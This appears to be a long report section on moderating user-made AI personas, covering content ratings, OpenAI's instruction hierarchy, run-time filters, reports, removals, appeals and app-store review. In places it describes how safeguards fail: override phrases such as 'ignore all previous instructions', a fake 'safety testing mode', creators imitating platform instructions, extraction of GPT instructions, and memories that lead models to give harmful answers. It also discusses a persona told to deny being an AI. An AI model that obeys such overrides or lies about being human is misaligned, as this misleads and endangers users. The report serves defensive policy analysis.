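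Mistakenly leaving a persona out of recommendations does less damage than mistakenly rejecting it. In the earlier example of a million personas, a check wrongly flagged 180,500 acceptable ones. If the platform only stopped recommending them, their creators could still use them and send the links to friends, though the personas would lose much of their audience. It also makes sense to test personas more strictly before recommending them. A platform could list a new persona in search after a short test and recommend it only after a longer one.

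Unlisted status is a weak control where people share links. An unlisted persona could spread through Reddit forums and Discord groups like those Graphika studied without appearing in a search.

A private persona is limited to a single user, but that user may be the person at risk. A teenager with an eating disorder could write a cruel private "coach" in five minutes. There may also be a great many private personas. Character.AI's guidelines, as quoted by ConductAtlas, mention "hundreds of millions" of user-created characters, while Kieserman and colleagues cite 18 million. The guidelines don't explain the difference, but private personas could account for much of it. If so, a platform that reviewed only public listings would leave most of its personas unreviewed.

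### Do warnings work?

The best argument for labels is that they let adults choose while keeping fiction available. A label such as "jealousy, threats, infidelity" on a cheating-boyfriend persona would warn someone who has just left such a relationship, while leaving the persona available to everyone else. Labels would also make parental controls more useful. Meta announced in 2025 that parents would be able to block individual AI characters, but few parents could tell from names alone which ones to block. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours transparency and parental controls over age verification and blanket bans.

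However, people may ignore a warning or even find it attractive. *Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth* (Nije Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which 310 children and teenagers aged 7 to 17 read descriptions of invented video games and rated how much they wanted to play each one. Stricter age labels and symbols for violence both made the games more appealing, even to the youngest group. The experiment did not measure which games they went on to play. Still, it is a good reason to hide adult personas from teenage accounts instead of showing them behind an "18+" badge.

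For adults, the evidence comes mostly from studies of warnings about distressing texts, pictures and films. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand but did not make the material less upsetting. Some studies found that warnings had no effect on avoidance, while others found that they made people more likely to look. These experiments did not involve chatbots, and users who can change the subject may respond differently. But a platform shouldn't assume that a warning makes a harsh persona easier to bear.

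A persona's replies can also contradict the notice displayed with them. Common Sense Media found that Character.AI's companions sometimes claimed to be real despite the site's disclaimers.

Labels can help people find the worst material, as with the personas sexualising minors that Graphika found on Chub AI. Labelling such personas does not make them acceptable. For legal but disturbing themes, a platform could show a warning on the persona's profile without letting people search by that warning.

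### What a useful rating would state

An age alone gives users little idea of what to expect, and it implies more certainty than a test can provide. A better rating would describe the content and how the platform found it. For the court poisoner, it might look like this:

| Part of the rating | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Expected content | Murder, threats, descriptions of corpses |
| Other content found | Sex or romance in 3 of 50 long conversations |
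| Test date and method | 20 November 2026; typed messages only |
| Model version | The exact version in use that day |
| Confidence | Sex or romance in about 1% to 17% of similar conversations |
| Audience | Adults |

The range is wide because it is based on only 50 conversations. Most users would need only a line on the profile, such as "Murder and threats; occasionally turns romantic". Parents and reviewers could click to see the rest.

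The rating should lapse when the platform changes the model or the creator rewrites the definition. Retesting every persona each time would be expensive. Testing only the 48,000 busiest personas in Lee and Joseph's crawl would cost about $37,000 at the earlier estimate of 77 cents for 299 prompts, plus the cost of generating the replies. Long conversations would cost more. The accurate label for most other personas would be "not tested", and a platform could let adults open them but not recommend them to anyone.

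## Operator policies and filters that apply during the conversation

A platform can control conversations with a persona, whatever the persona's rating. The platform writes some of the model's instructions and can check messages during the conversation. These controls also cover private personas and untested ones.

### Who can tell a model what to do

A model's instructions come from the company that trained it, from operators and from users. An operator is a business or developer that builds a product on another company's model and accepts that company's rules. An app that runs its personas on an OpenAI model is an operator, while a platform that trains its own model is both the training company and the operator. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recognises the same three parties.

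When their instructions conflict, the model needs a way to choose. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody | No sexual content involving minors; no drug recipes with exact quantities |
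| System | OpenAI | OpenAI | No erotica or extreme gore, except where the context makes it appropriate, as in science or art |
| Developer | Operators | OpenAI | A maths tutor gives hints and withholds the answer |
| User | Users, plus some of OpenAI's defaults | Operators and OpenAI; users can also change the defaults | Don't lie; don't insult people gratuitously |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weaker defaults | Anyone, even by implication | Keep a professional tone; avoid swearing |

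The names are a little confusing. An operator's system prompt counts as a "developer" message here, because OpenAI reserves "system" messages for itself.

The model is supposed to ignore any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one. If two messages at the same level conflict, it should follow the later one. Attached files, web pages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. In a custom GPT, therefore, the model should obey the creator's written instructions but treat a command in an uploaded file only as information.

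OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared this edition with the old text and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The examples here come from the 2025 edition. OpenAI has since moved the rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root to user level, and may have moved others.

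### What operators can change

Operators can turn on many behaviors that are off by default. They can have the model argue one side of a political question, such as affirmative action, swear, or avoid revealing which company's model it is. Users can also override some defaults. If someone asks for a roast, OpenAI generally wants the model to follow that request over its default against abuse.

Operators can also narrow what the model does. The operator of a recipe app can have the model decline to discuss sports news, and a shop can have it steer customers away from competitors' products. The maths tutor should keep giving hints even if a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions.

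No system prompt can change OpenAI's root rules. In OpenAI's example, a library assistant should refuse to reproduce a copyrighted story even though its operator has authorised it to print any book in full. Even a message from OpenAI announcing a "safety testing mode" should not lead the model to write a sexual story about a schoolchild. The root rules also prohibit encouraging self-harm and praising violent extremism. The restriction on erotica is at system level, so OpenAI could permit it but an operator couldn't.

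Anthropic relies less on rank. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors for the model to weigh, with a few absolute limits, such as a ban on meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). A platform that uses Claude may therefore find it harder to predict from the document alone how the model will treat an unusual persona, and will need to test more. But a model trained to weigh circumstances might cope better with a case that no rule covers.

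### Where the persona's creator fits

None of these levels was designed for people who write characters on hobby sites, though OpenAI counts the creators of custom GPTs as developers, which puts their instructions above the user's. On a separate persona app, the app's owner is the operator and the creator is one of its users, but the app may paste the creator's text into its system prompt. Unless the app marks that text, the model can't distinguish the creator's sentences from the owner's.

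The model company can suspend an operator's account, and the operator usually has a business to lose. A persona creator usually has no contract with the model company and no verified identity, and is less likely than a business to face a product-liability claim. If the platform bans a creator's account, the creator can often open another. Yet the creator's text can influence as many conversations as a small company's product does.

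One of OpenAI's reasons for trusting developers also applies poorly to personas. OpenAI expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users to do worse in an open market. That may be true, but people usually worry that personas are too permissive, and the market may reward permissiveness. Wei and colleagues found popular personas somewhat less safe than random ones on most of the platforms they tested.

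### Three ways to rank a definition

A platform could give the definition an operator's authority, treat it as something the user wrote, or create a layer in between. Under OpenAI's ranking, these designs would have different results:

| Situation | Operator's authority | User's text | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition contradicts a platform rule | The definition may win | The platform wins | The platform wins |
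| A student tells a tutor persona to drop its rules | The tutor keeps to hints | The tutor gives the answer | The tutor keeps to hints, if the platform lets creators set such limits |
| The definition tells the persona to insult the user | It insults the user | It may treat the insults as the user's own request | It does what the platform allows |

Giving the persona definition an operator's authority keeps characters consistent, but it also gives the creator, a stranger, all of the operator's permissions. The definition can then override the platform's rules. Platforms usually put their instructions before the definition, and if the app sends the two as separate messages at the same level, the later one takes priority.

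Treating the definition as user text protects the platform's rules and suits private role-play, where the creator and the user are the same person. It works badly for a published tutor, because any student can cancel the tutor's instructions with a later message. Users may waive some protections for themselves, for instance by asking to be insulted. Giving the creator's text the same authority also lets the creator waive those protections for other users, who probably can't read the definition.

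A platform could adapt one of OpenAI's examples as a middle layer. In it, a shop called Acme puts a customer's preferences in quotation marks and tells the model to follow them on style but ignore anything that affects substance. The customer has asked for a thank-you at the end of every reply and free shipping whenever they request it. The model should add the thank-you but refuse the free shipping.

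A persona definition would need to control more than style, since a villain's motives and threats are part of the character. The platform would need to list what a definition may control, such as the character's name, voice, history, setting and treatment of others in the story. It would also list what a definition may not control, including whether the persona admits to being an AI, how it responds to talk of suicide, and whether it sends people to outside websites. The platform could give a verified school wider permissions than an anonymous account.

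OpenAI already has a similar rule for ChatGPT, where customisation may not override any principle above guideline level. A custom GPT's creator can change the tone but not the default against lying, although an operator with a separate app can change both. Taken literally, the rule is too strict for fiction. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec had a user-level default of being "rationally optimistic", so a gloomy poet persona would have broken it. OpenAI has since retired much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That change may have removed some of these oddities.

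The middle layer is the best of the three for public role-play, but it depends on the model keeping the layers separate. A creator could write text that appears to end the quotation and then imitates the platform's instructions. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in specially marked blocks, because otherwise it can be extremely hard for a model to distinguish inserted commands from the developer's own.

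### A persona told never to admit it is an AI

Suppose a creator publishes a persona named Rosa, a night-shift baker, with an instruction that she is human and must never admit to being an AI. After talking to her most evenings for a month, a man writes that he isn't playing any more and needs to know whether a real person is typing.

A reviewer could have found that instruction in seconds and removed it. Rosa might still claim to be human, because the rest of her definition describes a woman who gets up at midnight to bake bread, and the base model is instructed to stay in character.

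If the base model is Claude, Rosa should tell him that she is an AI, however the platform ranks her definition. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes an Anthropic rule that forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know, even while it plays another AI persona.

With one of OpenAI's models, the answer depends on where Rosa runs. In the 2025 edition, honesty was a user-level default that an operator could override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI illustrates this with Fred, a bot whose operator tells it to dodge questions about whether it runs on GPT-4, and marks Fred's evasive answer as correct. Hiding a supplier's name is much less serious than letting a lonely man believe he is talking to a person, but both instructions override the same default. OpenAI adds that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies, which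 would give it grounds to act against the operator's account, though too late to affect this conversation.

In an app that gives creators an operator's authority, an OpenAI model might deny being an AI. If the definition has only a user's authority, the man's later plea for a straight answer should prevail. If the definition ranks between operator and user, the answer depends on the platform's own rule. As a custom GPT, Rosa should also admit to being an AI, because customisation in ChatGPT can't override the honesty default.

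The hard part is judging whether the user is sincere. A player might ask a ghost in a haunted house "Are you even real?" as part of the story, and may not want a lecture about language models in reply. The man's message is easier to judge because he says he has stopped playing. In unclear cases, the model should lean towards telling the truth. One sentence out of character only briefly interrupts a player's story, but someone who asked sincerely and got the wrong answer may go on confiding in a person who doesn't exist.

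### How well models keep to the ranking

A ranking helps only if models follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. It describes its compliance tests on its alignment blog. Researchers used models such as GPT-5 to help write prompts for each part of the Spec, and at least one researcher reviewed every prompt. A grader model then decides whether the tested model's reply complies, using a short note on what compliance requires. *SpecEval* (2025) also tests models against their makers' published rules, using various combinations of candidate and judge models.

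A model could score well overall on such tests and still break a rule when a persona's definition repeats "never break character" five times. To check for this, a platform could write pairs of definitions that are identical except that one includes a sentence that breaks a platform rule, ask both versions the same questions, and count how often the extra sentence changes the answer. For Rosa, that sentence would be the one about never admitting to being an AI.

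Earlier tests of custom GPTs give only a rough idea of how well the ranking holds. Most of the GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues tested revealed their hidden instructions, but whether that breaks the ranking depends on what each creator had written. Under the 2025 Spec, a model told never to use a certain word may disclose that instruction when asked, if the developer didn't mark it as confidential. A failure rate therefore means little unless the testers know which instructions were in force.

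Users can also overcome a model's refusal by repeating the request, as Salmani and Lewis found, even though users gain no authority during a conversation.

The best recent measurements concern stored memories, which may contain no instructions. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same harmful questions with and without harmless memories of a user's past chats. They tested five memory systems, retrieving three memories for each question, and used an automatic judge to decide whether each reply was harmful.

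Memories increased the overall rate of harmful replies for every model and memory system. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. The smallest increase was for GPT-4o mini, from 23.1% to 26.8%, and the largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9.0% to 30.9%. On questions about self-harm, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%.

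In one example, the model refused a dangerous request when it had no memories. After retrieving the user's chats about hiking, it treated the same request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. The effect was strongest when the memories matched the subject of the harmful question. Someone who has spent months telling a persona about loneliness and depression may have given it memories that make a later question about self-harm seem ordinary.

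Ranking instructions doesn't solve this, because a memory that someone enjoys hiking changes how the model interprets a request without instructing it to do anything. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's current Spec has a new subsection on how memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Guo and colleagues tested general assistants rather than fictional characters, so the effect could be larger or smaller on a persona platform. But neither a review of the definition nor a behavioural test in a fresh chat would include the memories.

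### What filters can see

Platforms use run-time filters to check messages during a conversation. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. A conversation filter checks the whole exchange, after every message or from time to time. All three can use the same tools as definition review, from word lists to LLM judges. When a filter detects a problem, the platform can block the message, have the model write another reply, display a helpline number, end the chat or alert staff.

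How much a filter has to read depends on the harm:

| Case | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|
| The court poisoner names a working dose | The reply alone |
| A companion promises to support a plan to eat nothing tomorrow | The reply and the message before it |
| A persona flirts with someone who gave her age as 13 an hour ago | The reply and a much earlier message |
| Old Tam calls the sea calm enough for a user with a real boat | The reply and a stored memory |

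A reviewer reads the definition before any of these messages exist. A filter that reads only the messages may lack context, such as that the persona's picture shows a child or that the definition set up a game in which a threat is harmless. A filter should therefore receive the definition along with the conversation.

Chai's early safety system shows how little moderation a platform might do during a chat. According to *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), creators chose a name, an image and keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent". Chai then fed thousands of logged conversations into each new persona, collected its replies, and discarded the persona if a classifier judged them insufficiently safe. This was a behavioural test before publication, and in one respect it was better than testing with five invented prompts, because it used text people had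 actually typed.

Once a persona was live, Chai logged its conversations, let users flag replies and periodically reviewed some exchanges. It had trained its base model to give safe replies, but the paper describes no filter that stopped a bad reply before the user read it.

Lu and colleagues measured progress by the share of words in each day's conversations that appeared on a list of terms for hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The share fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy. That doesn't follow, because a companion that encourages a user to fast may use no listed words, while a murder mystery uses many. The paper also doesn't report how many personas the test rejected or how often the classifier was wrong.

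According to OpenAI's 2025 account, the company also runs automated monitoring during use to detect violations of its usage policies. After human review, it may refer cases to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It can also block particular requests and watch for unusual activity. OpenAI keeps these measures outside the model partly because the model often lacks the context to judge misuse. For example, a scammer's polite email may look like any other.

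The model's own rules also protect users. If a user mentions losing a job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy rope, the 2025 Spec calls for a supportive reply that suggests a crisis helpline. This rule is at root level, so no persona definition should be able to switch it off. OpenAI can also vary its system-level rules with the user's age. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August that clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers. The same persona could therefore flirt with an adult but decline to flirt with a 15-year-old, without any change to its definition.

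### What filters cost

Even an accurate filter will often interrupt harmless stories, because conversations contain many replies. Suppose an output filter wrongly stops one acceptable reply in 1,000. If its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 10% of conversations that are 100 replies long (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10). Horror and crime stories will be interrupted more often than chats about wildlife.

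Replacing a reply does less damage than showing an error message. If a persona playing a court poisoner starts to name a dose, the software can have the model write another version in which he keeps it secret, which also gives the user a better scene. But replacing the reply is the wrong response to a user who seems to be in real danger and needs a plain statement outside the story.

Filters also reduce privacy. People use personas to rehearse coming out as transgender or to talk about self-harm, and a filter that covers the whole conversation has to process all of it. The software can score each message and then discard it. Chai, however, kept its users' conversations, replaying logged ones into new personas and using recent ones to retrain its model. OpenAI prevents the creators of custom GPTs from reading users' chats, but its own reviewers may read a chat that its monitoring has flagged.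 Before people start talking, a platform should tell them whether it keeps their conversations and who may read them, in language plain enough that they will read it.

Filters can also act too late. Many chat services display a reply as the model writes it, so if the filter waits for the full text, the user may already have read the harmful part. Holding back each reply until the check is finished avoids this but makes the chat slower. A platform could hold back only replies on dangerous subjects, such as suicide, and show the rest as they are written.

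Filters that look for a pattern across messages act later still, because they need several messages to find one. Most of the conversations that became unsafe in Liao and colleagues' seven-turn tests did so by the third turn, so a check after every ten messages would have come too late. User reports come even later, and someone who likes what a persona encourages may never report it. Guo and colleagues propose checking earlier, by having the model consider before it answers whether a memory has made a harmful request seem legitimate. In their experiments, this reduced the harm from memories and largely preserved the benefits of personalisation.

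Filter records can also improve the review of definitions. If one persona triggers the filter far more often than similar personas with similar users, something in its definition is probably the cause, and a person should reread it.

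## Edits, reports, removals and appeals after publication

An approved persona may need another review even if it never triggers a filter, because most of what the reviewer approved can change afterwards. The creator can rewrite the greeting, and the platform can move the persona to a model that answers differently.

OpenAI's custom GPTs moved to new models several times in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although business and education customers could keep using it in custom GPTs until 3 April. OpenAI then retired the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March. GPTs that had used a retired model moved automatically to the closest version of GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. A GPT's answers could therefore have changed even if its creator had not edited it.

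Later in the year, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reported in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026) that a GPT stopped carrying data from an outside service over to the next message after GPT-5.6 arrived. This is one complaint about a technical fault, but a persona's refusals could also change after a model update.

### Approving a version

In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI describes automatic checks when a creator first makes a GPT shareable and when they submit it to the store. OpenAI gives these as examples and doesn't mention a check when the model changes.

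It would be safer for each approval to cover only one version of a persona on one version of the model. The platform could store the approval with a hash of the definition, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters a single character. The record would also include the exact model, the platform's own instructions, the date of the rules and the tests the persona passed. If any of these changed, the platform would know the approval was out of date.

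An edit would then create a new version, and users would keep getting the old one until the new one passed review. This prevents a creator from getting approval for a harmless text and then replacing it. But a hash can't show whether an edit matters. Changing a character's age from 18 to 13 alters one digit, while fixing the spelling in a long back story may alter hundreds of letters. Reviewers should therefore see exactly which words changed.

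Different events call for different amounts of work:

| Event | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The creator edits the text, picture or files | Check the changes automatically, and send changes of age, identity or purpose to a person |
| The platform changes the model or its own instructions | Repeat the same prompts on a random sample and on the busiest personas |
| The platform changes a rule | Search approved definitions for the subject of the rule |
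| A persona becomes popular | Run a longer test |
| Reports or filter hits rise | Have a person read the definition with the flagged replies |
| A linked outside service changes | Test the persona again, because the definition's hash will still match |

A platform should test personas again when it changes the model, but it needn't test all of them. Testing 18 million personas with five prompts each, at 1.3 cents per persona, would cost about $234,000, plus the cost of the replies. Testing a random sample of 1,000 would cost $13 and would probably be enough to reveal a rise from 5% to 8% in the share of personas that fail. The sample wouldn't identify most of the failing personas, but a general rise would suggest a fault in the new model, which the company should fix in the model itself.

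### What users can report

Users can usually report either a reply or the whole persona. OpenAI has separate options for reporting a conversation and reporting a custom GPT, and a different form for trademark complaints. Character.AI users can flag messages, group chats or characters.

Users need to be able to report both individual messages and whole personas. If the fictional Dr Hale tells a worried user that he really is a doctor, the reviewer needs to see that message, because the definition looks innocent. A persona of Molly Russell is unacceptable whatever it says, so users should be able to report it without starting a chat.

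Platforms should compare the number of reports about a persona with its number of chats. Forty reports about a persona with 373 chats (more than one per ten chats) are far more worrying than 4,000 about one with 197 million (about one per 50,000). Even a high rate may come from a rival creator or an organised campaign, so it should prompt a review rather than automatic removal. OpenAI's policy also allows it to act against people who submit clearly unfounded complaints.

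People who report something often hear nothing back, which gives them little reason to report the next problem. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate used the account of an invented 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful ChatGPT replies (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). OpenAI answered one report within two weeks but didn't identify which one. The reports concerned ordinary ChatGPT, not custom GPTs, and OpenAI may have read the reports it didn't answer.

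If a report is justified, the platform can act without closing the creator's account. OpenAI, for example, can keep a GPT off the store's home page, remove it from the store, or block everyone except its creator from using it.

### Finding the copies

Removing one persona achieves little if the same text is available under another name. Anyone can download character cards from Chub AI, and the instructions behind other personas are often easy to obtain. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) extracted the instructions and the uploaded files of most of the GPTs it tested.

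OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists hash-matching and blocklists among the company's tools. An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, so a creator can defeat it by adding a comma. Software that compares the meaning of texts can find lightly rewritten copies, and similar software can match a cropped or recoloured picture to the original.

Both methods may miss personas that share a subject but no text. In *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios*, Barrientos found one persona named after Epstein with hundreds of interactions, an "Epstein Island RPG" with 7,000, and a Ghislaine Maxwell persona with nearly 10,000. Removing only the first would have left the two busier ones. After a removal, the moderator should search for the people and places involved and check the creator's other personas.

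A match should lead to a review, because creators share templates, so unrelated personas may have long passages in common. If someone copies a harmless persona and adds abusive instructions, the platform should remove the copy and leave the original alone.

### What happened after outsiders complained

After testing 782 custom GPTs, Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI evidence of the violations they found, including example conversations. OpenAI replied five days later, expressed interest, and directed them to a public form that they would have had to fill in for each GPT. They considered this unfeasible. At three minutes per form, reporting the 459 GPTs that failed their test would have taken about 23 hours.

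The researchers watched the store for another two weeks, during which seven of the reported GPTs disappeared. According to *Towards Safer Chatbots*, these included GPTs for giving teenagers sexual guidance, simulating romantic partners, cheating at school and hacking illegally. If the email covered all 459 failures, OpenAI removed about 1.5% of them.

That is a poor response to evidence that a moderator could have checked in an afternoon, at least for the GPTs whose names showed that they broke the rules. But 1.5% is not a fair measure of OpenAI's enforcement. Most of the GPTs had failed on prompts that the base model also failed, so removing them would have protected nobody. The researchers also couldn't tell whether OpenAI removed the seven GPTs because of their email or would have removed them anyway.

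On Character.AI, the public evidence comes mostly from journalists who searched for forbidden personas:

| Date | What they found | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The Telegraph found personas of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey | Character.AI deleted them |
| Late 2024 | Futurism found "Your Uncle", which advertised sexual aggression | Still live when Futurism published its article |
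| October 2025 | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found personas of Epstein, school shooters and a fake doctor | Epstein personas were on the site when Barrientos looked later |

Barrientos adds that Character.AI removed personas of the sex offender Jimmy Savile and of murder victims only after press attention. The article doesn't prove that Character.AI left the original Epstein personas up, because it is undated and the later ones may have been new copies.

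These cases can't be used to calculate a removal rate, because news coverage leaves out the personas that moderators delete promptly. But "Jeffrey Epstein" is not coded slang, so once a news organisation had reported such personas, a search for the name would have found any that remained, and a daily search would have found new ones.

### Figures on removals and delays

A platform could settle much of this by publishing how many personas it removed, why and how quickly. OpenAI has to publish some moderation figures for the European Union. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers custom GPTs along with ChatGPT, its search feature, the Sora video generator and a developer forum. The letter gives no count of removed GPTs and no response time. It explains how OpenAI calculated its figures, which are in separate spreadsheets.

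The method makes the response times hard to interpret. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each had. Suppose one subcategory had 1,000 reports and a median of 2 hours, and another had three reports and a median of 200 hours. The category's published figure would be 101 hours, although nearly all the reports were in the subcategory with the 2-hour median. Several small, quick subcategories could also hide a large backlog in another. In the spreadsheets, "0 hours" means anything up to half an hour.

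The figures also can't show what share of OpenAI's GPT removals were mistakes, which a creator would want to know. The company's report for 2024 says that a new version of its moderation model scored 42% better than the previous one on an internal test, but that only compares the two models.

Larger platforms have similar trouble informing people of decisions. The accounting firm KPMG compared independent audits under the same EU law for 2024/2025. In 43% of the reports, the auditors gave a negative opinion on the duty to notify people promptly and tell them how to challenge a decision, a higher share than for any other duty.

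### Chats with a persona that has gone

When a platform removes a persona, users other than its creator may have months of conversation with it. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* says the creator may still be able to use a restricted GPT privately, but doesn't cover other users' existing chats. By contrast, when OpenAI retires a model, it keeps the old conversations and continues them on a newer model.

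When a platform removes a persona, it should usually stop the persona from replying but let users read and download their old chats. Someone who used a persona to rehearse coming out has a reasonable claim to their own words, even if the persona broke a rule they had never heard of. The platform should withhold illegal material and tell the user why. If the persona was a companion, a notice saying that it is gone and that the user did nothing wrong would be kinder than an error message.

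The company may also keep its own copy. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) describes Character.AI's plan to sell the account data and chat logs of about 21 million users. Removing a persona from the catalogue therefore does not guarantee that the company has deleted the conversations.

### The creators' side

Creators have the opposite complaint, that platforms remove harmless things without explaining why. In the forum thread *Custom GPT's under review because of violaions*, which appears to date from early 2024, one creator found that their GPT, Finance Counselor, had become private. They had received no email and couldn't edit the GPT during the appeal. Another creator had lost a GPT that explained words and context to people with Asperger's syndrome, and couldn't work out which rule it had broken.

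The other users could only guess at the reason, and suggested that the titles sounded like offers of financial or medical advice. The maker of a demonstration GPT for an invented pizza chain called "Sora Dough" suspected that the name had matched OpenAI's Sora. Someone else got a GPT past the scanner by deleting every mention of OpenAI and its image generator.

OpenAI staff replied in the thread that they were investigating the alerts. They later said they had made an update, after which some alerts disappeared. This suggests that at least some of the flags were mistakes. Creators who had already appealed had to cancel the appeal before they could edit again.

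In another thread, *Why was my CustomGPT de-listed?*, the makers of a web-browsing GPT and a video summariser complained that OpenAI had removed theirs but left similar ones in the store. These creators had an interest in the outcome, and some may have broken a rule without realising it. But creators who don't know why their GPT was removed can't fix the problem or tell whether the decision was fair or a mistake.

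The current procedure still gives creators too little information. Under its policy, OpenAI "may notify" people with details and reasons. ConductAtlas reads OpenAI's terms as allowing it to remove any GPT at any time without notice. A creator can appeal through a link in the notification email or an online form, and OpenAI emails the result. Until then, the creator can't edit or share the GPT. OpenAI's help page repeats its paragraph on approved appeals under the heading for denied ones, so it doesn't help creators whose appeals are denied. Most custom GPTs are close to retirement, so these details matter mainly as a lesson for plugins and other platforms.

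Freezing a persona during an appeal has a purpose, since the reviewer needs to judge the version that caused the complaint. But if the platform stores versions, it can freeze that one and let the creator work on a draft. A fair notice might then look like this invented one:

> Dr Hale, version 7, has been hidden from search since 20 November because it broke the rule that a persona may not claim real medical qualifications when a user sincerely asks. In 2 of 50 test conversations, Dr Hale told a user who had left the story that he was a licensed doctor. An automatic test found this and a moderator confirmed it. You can edit a draft now. If you appeal, a different moderator will reply within seven days.

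The platform tells the creator which rule is at issue, what the evidence is and which version of the persona it concerns. The creator can then correct the definition or argue that the user was still playing. The platform doesn't have to reveal all its test prompts, because that would help people evade them. In serious cases, such as sexual content involving a child, it should remove the persona first and explain afterwards.

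If the base model would have made the same claim without the definition, the notice should state that too. OpenAI automatically records each account's violations and can close accounts for repeated ones. A fault in the company's own model shouldn't count as a violation by the user.

Having people review appeals needn't be very expensive. In the earlier example of a million personas, the check wrongly flagged 180,500. If one in ten of those creators appealed and a moderator spent five minutes on each case, the work would take about 1,500 hours and cost roughly $23,000 at the UK wage that Rodriguez and colleagues used. Difficult cases would take longer. A platform that can't afford to review appeals should reject fewer personas automatically.

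### Removals for rights holders

Copyright removals differ from others because the owner of a character can object to a persona even if it behaves perfectly. A Hermione Granger persona that helps with homework is as vulnerable to removal as one that insults people. These personas are also easy to remove in bulk because their names and pictures identify them.

The best-documented case is Character.AI's mass deletion of Warner Bros. Discovery characters, which Futurism reported in December 2024. The company told Futurism that it acts quickly when someone reports a character that infringes copyright or breaks its rules. It acknowledged removing a group of flagged characters but didn't say in the quoted statement who had reported them.

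Creators should be able to see who complained and which work the complaint concerns, because rights holders sometimes make mistakes. A studio that made a film about King Arthur doesn't own King Arthur, and if it searched for his name, it would find personas with no connection to the film.

Disney, which has since bid for Character.AI's assets, also demanded that the company remove Disney characters. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that Kentucky cites this demand in its complaint of 8 January 2026, but gives neither the date of the demand nor Character.AI's response. Kentucky uses the demand to support a claim about child safety, along with personas modelled on characters from "Paw Patrol", "Bluey" and "Sesame Street" that it says enticed children to the site. A copyright complaint can therefore get personas that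 attract young children removed, but only if the copyright owner chooses to make one.

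## What app-store review and game mods show

App stores and game-mod sites have published strangers' work for longer than any persona platform has. A store checks each program before listing it. A mod site hosts players' changes to existing games, such as new costumes, maps or rules, and often lists them before anyone has reviewed them. The stores also have direct power over personas, because services such as Character.AI rely on Apple's App Store and Google Play to reach people's phones.

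### How a store reviews an app

App-store review starts with the developer's identity. Apple charges developers $99 a year and registers them under a legal name. Google charges them $25 once and also checks their identity. Persona creators can usually start with little more than an email address.

The developer then submits the app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* call for a finished version, a demo account if the app needs a login, live servers, and notes on any feature that isn't obvious. Apple scans the app for malware and reviews it. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) describes the review as a mix of people and AI. If the app breaks a rule, Apple rejects it, and the developer can fix the fault and resubmit, or appeal. Apple also reviews updates. The developer has to describe each new feature, and Apple rejects generic descriptions.

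Google Play follows broadly similar steps. Its Play Protect software also keeps scanning apps on people's phones after they are installed. Google Play's rules require apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

Persona platforms could easily borrow the notes for reviewers. The creator of a concentration-camp guard for a historical drama has only a few lines of definition to show that the portrayal is critical. In a separate note, the creator could explain the drama, the guard's part in it and how the persona should respond if a user starts admiring him. A dishonest creator could also write a good note, but the reviewer could then test the persona against its stated purpose.

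### What Apple's figures cover

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives the latest full-year counts:

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Apps in the store | 2,172,472 |
| Submissions reviewed, including updates | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 |
| Submissions approved after a rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed | 166,899 |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 |
| Apps restored on appeal | 423 |
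| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 |

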